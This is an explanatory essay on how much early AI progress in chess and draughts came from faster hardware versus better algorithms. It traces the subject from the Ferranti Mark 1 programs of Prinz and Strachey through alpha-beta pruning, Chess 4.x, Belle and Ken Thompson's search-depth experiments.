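# The role of hardware in AI progress: the Ferranti Mark 1, Deep Blue and early machine learning

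## Search, learning and the measures of computer speed

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a practical subject around 1950, when the first general-purpose electronic computers reached people who wanted to do more with them than arithmetic. Much of the early effort went into game-playing programs, which searched through possible moves, and learning programs, which adjusted their own numbers until their output fitted a set of examples. Both kinds improved enormously over the next half century. In 1951 Dietrich Prinz's chess program for the Ferranti Mark 1, a computer in Manchester, could only find checkmates two moves away. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

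A common explanation for AI progress is that computers became faster and gained memory, and that new ideas mattered much less. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. In chess, where their records run from 1957 to 2019, it explains 88%, and everything else, including better algorithms, explains the remaining 12%.

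The 88% figure may overstate the role of computing power. Computers got faster over those decades while programmers also learned more, and when two causes rise together, a statistical fit can attribute most of the effect to whichever one the researchers measured. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power and treated algorithms as part of what it left unexplained.

### Hardware, algorithms and money

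Compute is the number of elementary operations a computer performs on a task. Hardware progress means machines that provide more speed or memory for the same money. Algorithmic progress means getting a better result from the same compute, or the same result from less.

Spending is a third factor, and it is easy to mistake for hardware progress. A laboratory that runs ten times as many operations as it did last year may have bought a machine that does ten times as much for the same price, or it may have bought ten machines. Thompson and colleagues found that designers paid to increase their computing power faster than the underlying hardware improved, so part of the apparent hardware progress came from larger budgets. They counted operations because dollars alone would understate the growth in computing, since a dollar buys far more computing in one decade than in the decade before.

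### How a program chooses a move

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described the method that most later chess programs refined. Each legal move leads to a new position and each reply leads to another, so the possibilities branch like a tree. One move by one player is called a ply, and a full chess move is two plies. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces the word to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning.

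In principle a program could follow every branch to the end of the game and work backwards to a perfect first move. Shannon put the number of variations at 10^120. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, the first move would take over 10^90 years. (The division actually gives about 10^106, which hardly helps.)

A chess program stops searching at some depth and estimates the value of the position with an evaluation function, a formula that scores it without looking further ahead. Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts 0.5 for each pawn with certain positional weaknesses, and adds 0.1 for each available move. The score is White's total minus Black's. Shannon offered the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough guesses.

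The minimax rule uses these scores to choose a move. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the minimum of its three replies. White's moves are therefore worth +1, −7 and −6, and White chooses the maximum, +1. A deeper search alternates minimum and maximum in the same way, from the last ply back to the first.

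### What looking ahead costs

If every position has b legal moves (the branching factor), a search d plies deep ends in b^d positions. Chess has a branching factor of about 35, so a four-ply search ends in 35^4, or about 1.5 million, positions. Each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by about 35.

Shannon used a figure of about 30 legal moves per position, which he rounded to a thousand possibilities for each full move. Three moves by each side then give a billion positions. At one microsecond per position, a speed he called very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move and 10 hours to play its half of a 40-move game. With 35 legal moves instead of 30, each move would take about half an hour.

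By Shannon's figures, a machine a thousand times faster could look only one full move further ahead in the same 16 minutes. This arithmetic underlies the argument in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) that the nearly linear rise in the best chess programs' ratings from the mid-1960s to 2011 is a corollary of Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can hold. Because computer speed grew exponentially and the search tree grows exponentially with depth, search depth increased steadily.

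### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can get the minimax answer without scoring every position. In Shannon's example of nine positions, the program first finds that White's first move is worth +1. The first reply it scores to the second move is worth −7. Black could play that reply, so the second move cannot be worth more than −7, and the program skips the other two replies. If the −6 reply comes up first under the third move, the program skips two more and reaches the same decision after scoring five of the nine positions.

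This is alpha-beta pruning. Edwards and Hart (1963), in *The α-β Heuristic*, a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a theorem for the best case, which they credited to a colleague named Levin. In modern notation, the program must score b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 final positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. With three moves per position and four plies, that is 17 positions out of 81. The cost falls from b^d to roughly b^(d/2), so the same effort reaches almost twice the depth. For chess the formula gives these counts:

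| Depth in plies | Plain minimax | Alpha-beta at its best | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18-fold |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | 613-fold |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 | 21,000-fold |

The program saves the most work when it tries the best move first at every turn, but it cannot know which move that is. With the worst ordering it saves nothing. Real programs come close to the best case. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) cite reports of four chess programs whose trees were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the theoretical minimum. They warn that searching to an odd number of plies makes such figures look better, and that the usual minimum is larger than it needs to be.

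Memory also helps, because the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position, and a program that stores positions it has already scored doesn't have to score them again. Plaat and colleagues found that allowing for this reduced the smallest possible chess tree at nine plies by a factor of four.

None of this was in Shannon's paper. Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that Shannon, Turing and the other early chess programmers had not noticed alpha-beta. In a letter in the SAILDART (1974) archive, McCarthy recalled that he coined the name but never realised that the simple version gives the same answer as full minimax; Edwards and Hart discovered and proved that.

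Alpha-beta is algorithmic progress in the strict sense, since it gets the same result from less compute, and a 21,000-fold saving counts against the view that ideas contributed little. But the saving depends on search depth. On a machine that can search only two plies, alpha-beta reduces the compute needed by a factor of 18 at most, and the factor reaches the thousands only when the hardware can search deeper. The gains from hardware and from the algorithm multiply each other, so it is hard to say how much of the total is due to either.

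### Every move, or only the promising ones

Shannon used the term "type A strategy" for searching every move to a fixed depth, which is now usually called full-width search. He thought it would be slow and would also play badly, because it stops at the set depth even in the middle of an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for a single ply.

Shannon preferred a form of selective search that he called type B. In his sketch, the program follows forcing lines until the position settles, searching at least two moves deep and at most about ten. A second formula decides which moves to consider, giving high scores to checks, captures and attacking moves and middling scores to defensive ones. The approach was inspired by human players. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered 44 positions before picking a move, while Shannon's three-move search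 would have to consider a billion.

Selective search can discard the winning move because it drops moves that look unimportant, and in chess a move that appears to give away a piece may be the strongest. Alpha-beta avoids this risk by dropping only moves that provably cannot affect the result. Marsland judged selective methods generally unreliable but acknowledged the appeal of searching a much smaller tree.

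According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers favoured selective search until the 1970s, when more processing power and more efficient algorithms put full-width programs ahead. The winning programs still combined the two methods. Marsland describes the standard design of 1986 as a full-width search of the first few plies with a selective search below it.

### Learning from examples

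Shannon guessed his values of 0.5 and 0.1, but a learning program finds such numbers using examples with known right answers. For each example, it computes its own answer and shifts each adjustable number a little in the direction that reduces the error. It usually goes through the whole set of examples many times.

In the simplest version, every example involves every adjustable number, so the number of multiplications in one pass through the data is roughly the number of examples times the number of adjustable numbers. Ten adjustable numbers and a thousand examples require about ten thousand multiplications, while a million of each require about a trillion. Programs with more adjustable numbers also generally need more examples to set them well, so the two tend to grow together.

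This growth is slower than b^d. A machine a hundred times faster can handle ten times as many examples and ten times as many adjustable numbers, but the same speedup adds less than two plies to a full-width chess search. Search also requires computation at every move, whereas most of the computation for learning is done in advance.

Shannon briefly considered a chess program that improves itself. A higher-level program would vary the coefficients of the evaluation function and keep the values that won the most games. He wrote that the methods thought of so far did not seem very practical and didn't elaborate, but his estimate of playing time supplies one reason. At 10 hours for the machine's half of a game, a hundred trial games would take about six weeks of running day and night, and a hundred games is not many for telling good coefficients from lucky ones.

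### Measuring speed and memory

Instructions per second measures how many basic operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, a machine carries out each second. It is an imperfect way to compare machines because their instructions differ. Some computers can multiply in a single instruction while others need a routine, and a machine that handles longer numbers does more with each instruction.

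Floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) counts only arithmetic on numbers stored with a movable decimal or binary point. It is a good measure of speed for neural networks, learning programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable weights, because nearly all their work is multiplying and adding. Chess programs spend most of their time generating moves, comparing scores and looking things up, so FLOPS is a poor measure for them. Manufacturers also tend to quote peak rates, which ordinary programs seldom reach.

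In chess, positions per second measures the machine and the program together. Tighter code raises it on the same hardware, and a more elaborate evaluation function lowers it. It also doesn't account for pruning. A plain minimax program that scores a million positions per second needs half an hour for a six-ply search, while a program with perfectly ordered alpha-beta finishes in under a minute and a half at only a thousand positions per second. Thompson and colleagues used the number of positions in their chess analysis, so the 88% they credit to computing power may include some of the effect of programmers' skill.

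Memory is measured by its size, in bits or larger units such as bytes, and its access time, the delay in fetching one item. Shannon estimated that a three-move search needed only about 3,000 bits for its positions and working results, while the programs that Plaat and colleagues tested kept tables with room for about two million positions. A program can keep its list of standard openings in slow memory, as Shannon suggested, because it consults the list at most once a move, but a table of stored positions is useful only if looking up a score is faster than recalculating it.

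None of these measures includes price, so one has to divide each by the machine's cost to measure hardware progress.

### Measuring playing strength

The Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, measures the output side. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. For D = 200 the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should take 76 points from 100 games. The material for the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explains where the 400 comes from: the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and doubling that number gave a tidy formula in which one class is worth an expected score of about 75%.

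Equal gains on the Elo scale multiply a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by equal factors, and a gain of 400 points multiplies them by ten. Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computing power yields only linear improvement. In chess, that improvement is in Elo points, so a steady gain means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

Ratings are also meaningful only within the group of players whose games produced them. Thompson and colleagues used games between computers and humans up to 2006 and games between computers after that, so their single line of progress combines ratings from two different groups.

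## Chess and draughts on the Ferranti Mark 1, 1951 to 1952

Ferranti, a British electrical firm, installed its Mark 1 computer at Manchester University in February 1951. By the end of 1952, Dietrich Prinz had used it to solve chess problems and Christopher Strachey had played draughts against it. Alan Turing, who helped run the university's computing laboratory, had also written rules for playing a whole game of chess, which he worked through by hand. All three had the same hardware available but made very different amounts of progress, so their results help show how much of the difficulty was due to the machine.

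### The machine

The Ferranti Mark 1's designers described it in Bowden's *Faster Than Thought* (1953). Adding two numbers took 1.2 milliseconds and multiplying them took 2.16. The simplest instructions took just under a millisecond, so the machine executed roughly a thousand instructions a second. The popular claim that Deep Blue was ten million times faster starts from that speed.

The machine had two kinds of memory. The fast store consisted of eight cathode-ray tubes, like those in old television sets, which held each binary digit as a spot of charge on the screen. The charge soon faded, so the machine kept reading the spots and writing them back. The eight tubes held 10,240 digits, or 1,280 bytes in modern units. An instruction took 20 digits, so a program of 512 instructions would have filled the store and left no room to record the positions of the chess pieces.

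A magnetic drum held another 150,000 digits, about 19,000 bytes. The machine had to copy any part of a program on the drum into the fast store before running it. A read from the drum took 36 milliseconds, enough time for 30 additions, and a write took 63 milliseconds, enough for more than 50. One transfer could move 2,560 digits, a quarter of the fast store. The designers used a drum to save money, because a fast store of about 4,000 words would have needed over a hundred tubes.

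### Prinz's mate-in-two program

The last two items on the designers' list of early work for the machine were the design of fractionating towers and, finally, chess problems. Prinz, who worked for Ferranti, had a chess program running in November 1951. It solved only mate-in-two problems, in which White must find a first move that allows checkmate on the second, whatever Black replies.

Prinz left out castling, pawn promotion, en passant captures and the pawn's opening double step, and his program did not distinguish checkmate from stalemate. According to the unsigned account in Bowden, the aim was to get something working in the shortest possible time. If so, these omissions don't show that the machine was too small to hold the missing rules.

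Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate-in-two* reproduces Prinz's diagram of the search. It has four turns: White's first move, Black's reply, White's second move and Black's attempt to escape. At each turn the program generated the next possible move, checked that it was legal and went on to the following turn. The outcomes in the diagram work as follows:

1. If Black has no legal move at the fourth turn, the program counts the position as mate. A stalemated player has no legal move either, which is why the program confused the two.
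2. If White runs out of second moves without finding a mate, Black's reply has avoided it, and White's first move fails.
3. If Black runs out of replies and White can mate after every one of them, the first move is the solution.

The search was exhaustive in the sense that the program never skipped a move for looking unpromising, but it could drop a first move as soon as it found one good reply.

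Its first problem had only seven pieces. White had a king on f8, a rook on h1 and a pawn on g6, against Black's king on h8, bishop on g8 and pawns on g7 and h7. The program printed each first move as it tried it, starting with the white pawn capturing on h7. It then tried moving the rook to each square along the back rank, then up the h-file one square at a time. The thirteenth move, rook to h6, was the answer, and the program printed "mate".

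By then it had tried about 450 moves in 15 minutes, or about two seconds per move. About 100 of those moves were illegal. White has 16 legal first moves in this position and Black usually has seven or eight replies, so a search with no early stopping would have tried well over a thousand moves.

### Where the fifteen minutes went

The Mark 1 could carry out nearly two thousand instructions in two seconds. According to Bowden, the program spent a considerable part of that time testing whether a player had left his own king in check. It started with the squares a knight's move away from the king. For each one, it checked whether the square was on the board, whether it was occupied, by which colour, and whether the piece was a knight. It then ran similar tests for every other kind of piece that might give check. The routine took several hundred instructions, an appreciable fraction of a second,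 and the program ran it for move after move.

Drum transfers took the next most time. Prinz used one block of code for all four turns, and according to Chess Programming Wiki, the program copied its list of pieces, its list of squares and its place in the move generator to the drum to restore later. Sections of the program also moved to and from the drum, bringing the total to nine transfers for every legal move. Generating the moves took little time by comparison.

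We can use these figures to estimate how much time the small fast store added. About 350 legal moves at nine transfers each make 3,150 transfers, which would take 1.9 minutes if they were all reads and 3.3 minutes if they were all writes. The machine could also check a transfer for errors, which took 36 milliseconds, and checking every one would bring the total to as much as 5.2 minutes. A fast store large enough to make the drum unnecessary would therefore have cut the 15 minutes to between about 10 and 13.

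A faster processor would have made memory the larger problem. If the machine had executed instructions a hundred times faster but kept the same drum, the transfers would still have taken two or three minutes without error checks, and the same problem would have run only about five to eight times faster.

Better programming could have saved some of this time too. The account in Bowden calls the technique rather crude and suggests that better use of the fast store would have reduced the number of transfers. If Prinz gave each of the 64 squares its own 20-digit line, for example, a single copy of the board would have filled one of the eight tubes. Strachey's program stored a draughts position in less than a sixth of that space.

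### Strachey's draughts program

Strachey, a schoolteacher who programmed in his spare time, wrote a program that played draughts (checkers in American English) on the Ferranti. He sometimes gets the credit for a chess program on the same machine, but Prinz wrote that one.

Strachey's first attempt at a draughts program was for the Pilot ACE, a computer at the National Physical Laboratory near London. History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games* dates its first run there to 30 July 1951, when it used up all the machine's memory, and reports that Strachey turned to Manchester after hearing that the computer there had more. He may have turned to Manchester before that run, however. David Link, who reconstructed the Ferranti version, reports in the Computer Conservation Society's journal *Resurrection* that Strachey had already written to Turing on 15 May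 1951 about his "first effort at the Draughts", and takes this to mean a program for the Manchester machine. The dates on Strachey's papers show that he did most of the work on the Ferranti version in June and July 1952.

Draughts uses 32 squares, and the Ferranti handled numbers of 40 binary digits. Strachey gave each square one digit. The number B had a 1 wherever Black had a piece, W did the same for White, and K marked the kings. With two more numbers for tracking the search, a position took up five numbers, or 200 digits.

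This arrangement let the program find moves for many pieces at once. Suppose the move is a diagonal step that adds 4 to the number of the square. Multiplying by 2^4 shifts every digit four places, which moves every piece by that step simultaneously. For Black the program calculated

T = ((B & M) × 2^4) & ~W & ~B.

Here M removes the pieces on the last row, which have nowhere to go. The & operator keeps only the digits that are 1 in both numbers, and ~ swaps ones and zeros. The result has a 1 on every empty square that a black piece can reach by that step. This formula covers the whole board in a few instructions, whereas Prinz's program had to examine squares one by one. There are at most four such steps from any square. Captures needed extra work because one piece can take several others in a single turn.

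The routine for finding and making moves fitted into the fast store together with the positions, so the search needed no drum transfers. Strachey, writing in Bowden, put the time for one move at about a tenth of a second, twenty times faster than Prinz's program on the same machine. He credited the absence of transfers and the simplicity of draughts moves, and his compact storage of the board must have helped with both. Prinz could not have fitted a chessboard into a single 40-digit number, because it has 64 squares. It is unclear how much of the difference in speed came from the easier game and how much from better programming.

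Draughts has about ten legal moves in an average position, so looking three plies ahead meant considering about a thousand moves. This took between one and two minutes, which Strachey considered the most a player would put up with. Lack of memory had stopped him on the Pilot ACE, but the Ferranti's store had room for six plies. The limit was now speed, because a six-ply search at ten moves a second would have taken more than a day.

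His first version counted a piece as 1 and a king as 3 and looked a fixed number of moves ahead. The fixed limit led it to sacrifice pieces for no gain. When an opponent's piece was about to become a king, the program calculated a loss of two points. It could delay this by offering one of its own pieces, because the rules oblige a player to capture. The sacrifice lost one point but pushed the new king just beyond the last move the program examined, so the program scored the sacrifice as one point better than allowing the king. On the next turn it faced the same threat and gave away another piece. An opponent could leave his piece one step from the last row and wait while the program gave away the rest of its pieces.

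Strachey remarked that this fault would not have been easy to discover "without actually trying it out". His improved version continued each line until it reached two moves in a row without a capture, up to a limit of four plies. He also lowered the value of a king to 2½ so that the program no longer counted giving up two pieces to stop the opponent from getting a king as an even trade. These changes improved the method on the same machine, but Strachey had found the fault by running the program on it.

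With the new rule, the program played what Strachey called a tolerable game until few pieces were left. He printed the first game it played under that rule. The program played poorly in the ending, and he stopped after 34 moves because the result was obvious. His papers contain printouts of other games. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on the history of game-playing programs, credits his work with influencing Arthur Samuel's learning program for checkers in the United States.

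### Turochamp, a chess program worked by hand

Turing and the economist David Champernowne had a method for playing full games of chess, known as Turochamp. *Turing's Gambit*, the caption to a photograph from the Manchester laboratory, dates it to 1948. Turing published a set of rules of this kind in Bowden, with a game in which he had followed them on paper.

Under Turing's rules, the search covers every move and every reply, or two plies at full width. Beyond that it follows only forcing moves: recaptures, captures of undefended pieces, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates. When no forcing moves are left, the position is what Turing called "dead" and is scored. The same mixture of full-width and selective search was standard in 1986.

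The score is White's material divided by Black's. Turing preferred division to subtraction because it encourages a player who is ahead to exchange pieces. If White has 20 points and Black has 15, the ratio is 1.33. After an exchange of queens, worth 10 points each, White has 10 and Black has 5, so the ratio rises to 2 while the difference remains 5.

Most quiet moves leave the material unchanged, so a second formula ranked them. It gave a piece the square root of the number of moves it could make, plus one point if it was defended and another half-point if it was defended twice. Each pawn scored 0.2 points for every row it had advanced. Separate terms covered the safety of the king and the right to castle.

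ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* records two games played by Turing's method: a win against Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner, and a 29-move loss in 1952 to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie, whom Turing described as a weak player. Turing admitted that his rules could not deal with forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and called the scheme a caricature of his own play.

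A later game allows a rough test of whether faster hardware would have helped Turing's rules. In 2012 Garry Kasparov played a modern reconstruction of the program, which searched two plies ahead, and won in 16 moves. ChessBase's *Alan Turing plays Garry Kasparov at chess* notes that at five plies the same program chose different 14th and 15th moves, and that the new 15th move prevented an immediate mate. The extra speed of a modern computer therefore improved the program's choices only when it was used to search deeper. This is weak evidence, because it rests on two moves from one lost game, and the program would still be expected to lose to Kasparov at five plies.

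### Was the hardware the only obstacle?

The Computer History Museum, in *First Tests*, gives the usual explanation for Prinz's modest goal, which is that the computer "was not powerful enough to play a full game". His timings make it possible to check this. At two seconds for each final position, with 35 legal moves at every turn, choosing one move in an ordinary game would have taken roughly this long:

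| Depth in plies | Plain minimax | Alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 35 days | 82 minutes |
| 6 | 117 years | 2 days |

These times are somewhat optimistic because they leave out the work of scoring each position, which Prinz's program never had to do. But they also assume his slow routines. Turing estimated that a computer could count 30 legal moves in a second, compared with 45 seconds for a person. This is sixty times the rate at which Prinz's program tried moves, though counting moves is easier than making them and testing for check.

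Even at Prinz's speed, a two-ply program could have played its half of a 40-move game in about 27 hours. With alpha-beta pruning and a favourable move order, it would have needed an hour and a half. The museum's statement is therefore too strong if it means any full game at all. The Ferranti was fast enough to play a complete game of chess, though badly, but it needed a better program, preferably one with alpha-beta pruning.

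The Ferranti might still have had too little memory, since the program would also have needed the omitted rules and an evaluation function. David Horne's *1K ZX Chess* (1982) suggests that a kilobyte can be enough. It played whole games in 672 bytes on the Sinclair ZX81, a home computer with one kilobyte of working memory, which is less than the Ferranti's fast store held, though it too omitted castling, promotion and en passant.

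In some ways, the comparison makes the Ferranti look more capable than it was. The ZX81 had separate permanent memory containing routines for its keyboard and screen. Its processor ran at 3.25 million cycles a second and needed about ten cycles for a typical instruction, so it executed a few hundred times as many instructions per second as the Ferranti. However, each instruction handled only eight binary digits, and the processor spent much of its time producing the picture. Horne could also draw on thirty years of other people's programming experience. His program shows that a full game can fit into a very small memory, but it doesn't show that anyone in 1951 would have known how to write such a program.

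No programming technique known then or soon afterwards would have produced a strong chess player on the Ferranti Mark 1. Shannon's three-move search is six plies deep. Even with perfect pruning, it would have taken two days to choose a move at Prinz's speed, and 48 minutes at Turing's counting rate, which was sixty times faster.

Bowden (1953) concluded that both programming technique and machine performance would need considerable improvement before a computer could play a successful game against a person, which fits the timings. Bowden also judged that it would be impractical for any machine to compete with a competent human if Prinz's crude method were the only one available. That judgement may have been too pessimistic about future hardware. At four plies the crude method needed 35 days a move, but on a machine ten thousand times faster it would have needed five minutes.

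## How much playing strength faster search buys

By 1983, thirty years after Bowden's verdict on Prinz's method, a machine that examined every move was playing at master level. It used alpha-beta pruning, which Prinz did not have, but its main advantage over earlier chess programs was speed. It searched about eight plies deep, compared with four for the programs of the 1950s, so doubling the depth took about 25 years.

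### From the MANIAC to Mac Hack

In 1956 a group at the Los Alamos laboratory wrote a chess program for the MANIAC, a computer that carried out about 11,000 instructions a second, roughly ten times as many as the Ferranti. They shrank the board to 6 × 6 squares and left out the bishops to reduce the number of moves. The program examined every move to a depth of four plies and took more than ten minutes per turn. It beat a player who had learned the rules the week before and lost to a strong player who started without a queen.

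Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, which Thompson and colleagues date to 1957, played on the full board at a beginner's level. The 704 was about four times as fast as the MANIAC but still far too slow to search every move. Bernstein had the program pick seven moves at each turn, so a four-ply search ended in 7^4, or 2,401, positions and took about eight minutes. At five positions a second, a full-width search of 1.5 million positions would have taken three and a half days.

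Bernstein needed selective search partly because he lacked alpha-beta pruning. With the moves in the best order, a full-width alpha-beta search of four plies has to score 2,449 positions, almost exactly the number that Bernstein's program scored after discarding four-fifths of the moves at every turn. No program orders its moves perfectly, but even a search that scored twice as many positions would have taken only about a quarter of an hour.

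Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack, written at MIT for a PDP-6 computer, used alpha-beta but still searched only some of the legal moves. In its tournament settings it considered 15 moves at each of the first two plies, nine at each of the next two and seven at the fifth. That allows at most 127,575 final positions, compared with 52.5 million for all legal moves. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) describes computers as rank beginners until Mac Hack appeared in 1966, and puts Mac Hack at low Class C on the US Chess Federation's scale, a little above 1400. Mac Hack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament.

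The PDP-6 was perhaps six times as fast as the 704. By later measurements, a sixfold increase in speed adds about one ply of search depth and 200 rating points, which seems too little to turn a beginner into a tournament player. Better programming probably accounts for most of the progress in that decade.

### Why Slate and Atkin gave up selective search

Students at Northwestern University started a program called Chess in 1968. Under David Slate and Larry Atkin, it used selective search and won the first three US computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972. In 1973 they replaced it with Chess 4.0, a new program that searched every move.

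Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes the programmers' reasons for dropping the move selector. The last selective version, Chess 3.6, used one simple evaluation function both to score final positions and to choose which moves to explore earlier in the tree. It played at low Class C level, and the programmers expected its luck to end in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders". The code was such a mess that they had trouble finding the evaluation function in the listing. They had disliked the move selector for years, and a suggestion from psychologist Peter Frey prompted them to drop it.

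Selective search always risks discarding the best move, and the risk grows with depth. If the selector keeps the important move 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will keep every move of a four-ply line 81% of the time, but of an eight-ply line only 66% of the time. A faster machine with the same selector would look further ahead but miss a larger share of the important lines.

Faster machines also made it practical to search every legal move instead of a selected few. With ideal pruning, a six-ply search scores 6,749 positions if it considers 15 moves per position, and 85,749, about 13 times as many, if it considers all 35. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, explains the switch to searching every move as a way to take advantage of new, faster computers. But faster computers can't be the whole reason, because a news release for ACM's *Fourth United States Computer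 Chess Championship* (1973) lists Chess 4.0 on Northwestern's CDC 6400, the model its selective predecessors had used.

In January 1974 Chess 4.0 played in a tournament with 50 people and, according to Wall, earned a performance rating of 1736. This was well above low Class C, but the rating is based on six games, and Slate and Atkin had rewritten the whole program, so full-width search doesn't explain all of the improvement. The program still used chess knowledge to score positions, in a separate module, but no longer used it to decide which moves to ignore, which faster search made less necessary.

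### The same program on a faster machine

In 1976 the Northwestern program provided something close to a controlled test of faster hardware. Frey records in *CHESS 4.5* that the version from the 1975 US championship played two tournaments on a more powerful Control Data Cyber 170. In the first, in California, it won all five of its games against people rated between 1693 and 1784. One of them called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen". A true 1572 player would be expected to score about 28% per game against such opponents, and would have less than one chance in 600 of winning all five.

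The faster machine's contribution is harder to estimate because the program's earlier strength is uncertain. Frey reports in one place that Slate and Atkin considered it a Class C player, and in another that they estimated it at about 1800 in early 1976. According to Hsu and colleagues, Chess 4.5 was more than a full class (200 points) stronger on a Cyber 176 than on its regular machine, which was ten times slower. A tenfold speedup is 3.3 doublings, so the gain was at least 60 points per doubling.

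*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the program's successors passed a rating of 2000 in 1979. By then the software had changed too. In 1977 Slate and Atkin made the program calculate during its opponent's turn, gave more weight to king safety and improved its table of stored positions.

In September 1977 Chess 4.6 beat the grandmaster Michael Stean at speed chess, averaging seven seconds a move. Frey suggests that full-width programs may do better against people in fast games than at the normal pace. In tournaments the program took around 100 seconds a move. Cutting that to seven makes the search about 14 times smaller but only one and a half plies shallower, and people seem to lose more from the same cut in time.

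### Belle

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine with special circuits for generating and scoring chess moves. In *Belle Chess Hardware* (1988), they name speed as its advantage. In December 1978, Belle examined about 5,000 positions a second and beat Chess 4.7, which examined 3,600 a second on the Cyber 176. By 1980 Belle was examining 160,000 a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, which also says the machine cost $17,000. Supercomputers like the Cyber cost millions of dollars, according to *a short history of computer chess*.

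The increase from 5,000 to 160,000 is a factor of 32, or five doublings in about two years, which is much faster than chips were improving. Most of the gain came from building circuits for a single task. This is hardware progress, but it depended on the designers' knowledge of chess programming as well as on better components.

Belle's rating passed 2200, the threshold for a national master, in 1983. In an appendix from around that time, Slate and Frey wrote that the technical side of chess programming had changed little since 1978. They credited the improvement in play to hardware and "software finesse".

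| Program | Machine | Speed per second | Depth in plies | Level of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos chess, 1956 | MANIAC | 11,000 instructions | 4, on a 6 × 6 board | Beat a beginner |
| Bernstein's program, 1957 | IBM 704 | 5 positions | 4, selective | Beginner |
| Mac Hack, 1966 | PDP-6 | About 250,000 instructions | 5, selective | A little above 1400 |
| Chess 4.7, 1978 | Cyber 176 | 3,600 positions | 6 or 7 | About 2000 |
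| Belle, 1983 | Special-purpose | 160,000 positions | 8 | 2200 |

### Ken Thompson's depth experiments

The programs in the table differ in both speed and software. To isolate the effect of depth, Ken Thompson had Belle play copies of itself that differed only in how many plies they searched. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the details of Thompson's two experiments.

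The first, published in 1982, covered depths from three to eight plies. Versions one ply apart played five matches of 20 games each, 100 games in all. The four-ply version scored 16 points out of 20 against the three-ply version, and the five-ply version scored 14.5 against the four-ply version. Turning the Elo formula round converts a score s, as a fraction of the points, into a rating difference:

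D = 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)).

The two scores correspond to gains of 241 and 168 points. The average gain over all five matches was 246 points per ply, and it did not shrink with depth.

Condon and Thompson's second experiment, in 1983, used six versions, searching from four to nine plies. Each played 20 games against every other, for a total of 300. The average gain was 217 points per ply, but this time the gains shrank as the search got deeper. The fifth ply was worth about 335 points, the seventh about 205 and the ninth about 120.

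Matches of 20 games are too short to measure such differences precisely. Heinz estimated the standard error of a fractional score s from n games as √(s(1 − s)/n). For 14.5 points out of 20 this is 0.10, so the 95% range for the true expected score runs from about 53% to 92%, which corresponds to a gain of 20 to 425 rating points from that ply. Heinz concluded that neither experiment reliably measured the gain per ply, and that the decline at greater depth in the second could have been due to chance.

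### From plies to doublings of speed

A sixfold increase in speed buys about one more ply in a program with alpha-beta, according to Hsu and colleagues. This agrees with the theory, because the best case multiplies the work by roughly the square root of 35, or 5.9, for each ply. Six is 2^2.58, so one ply takes 2.58 doublings, and a gain of 217 points per ply becomes 217/2.58, or 84 points per doubling. *a short history of computer chess* puts the cost of a ply at a fivefold increase instead, which gives slightly higher figures:

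| Gain from one ply | Per doubling, if a ply costs 6× | Per doubling, if a ply costs 5× |
|---|---|---|
| 246 points (1982 average) | 95 | 106 |
| 217 points (1983 average) | 84 | 93 |
| 120 points (ninth ply, 1983) | 46 | 52 |

The usual rule of thumb was 100 rating points per doubling of search speed, which is at the high end of the estimates. In their 1995 paper, Hsu and colleagues state that Belle gained about 200 points per ply, or close to 100 per doubling, and that each extra ply requires a sixfold increase in speed. These figures are not quite consistent, since 200 points for a sixfold increase is only about 77 per doubling.

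### Does self-play exaggerate the gain?

Two copies of a program have the same evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions. The copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the shallower one does and a little more, so it is unusually good at punishing that particular opponent's mistakes. A different opponent can exploit weaknesses that one more ply doesn't fix. In 1977 the international master David Levy beat Chess 4.5 running on the fast Cyber 176, and Frey thought Levy had clearly exploited the program's inability to make long-range plans.

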